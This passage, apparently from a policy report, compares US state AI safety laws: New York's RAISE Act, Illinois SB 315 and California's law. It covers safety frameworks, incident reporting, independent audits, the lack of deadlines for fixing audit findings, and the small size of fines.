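| New York, RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | Published safety framework; reports of critical incidents within 72 hours |
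| Illinois, SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Similar to California's law, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. These audits will be external, but a company that expects one every year has a good reason to check for problems internally first.

None of the requirements described here sets a deadline for fixing problems found in an audit. California's law can impose one indirectly, because it requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If a large developer promised in its framework to fix serious findings within 60 days and then took a year, it would be breaking the law. But developers write their own frameworks and can leave that promise out.

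The fines are also small for companies of this size. New York's law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and its maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue. A delayed release could easily cost more. Regulators could strengthen all four sets of rules by requiring each developer to report how many serious audit findings are overdue and who agreed to the delays.
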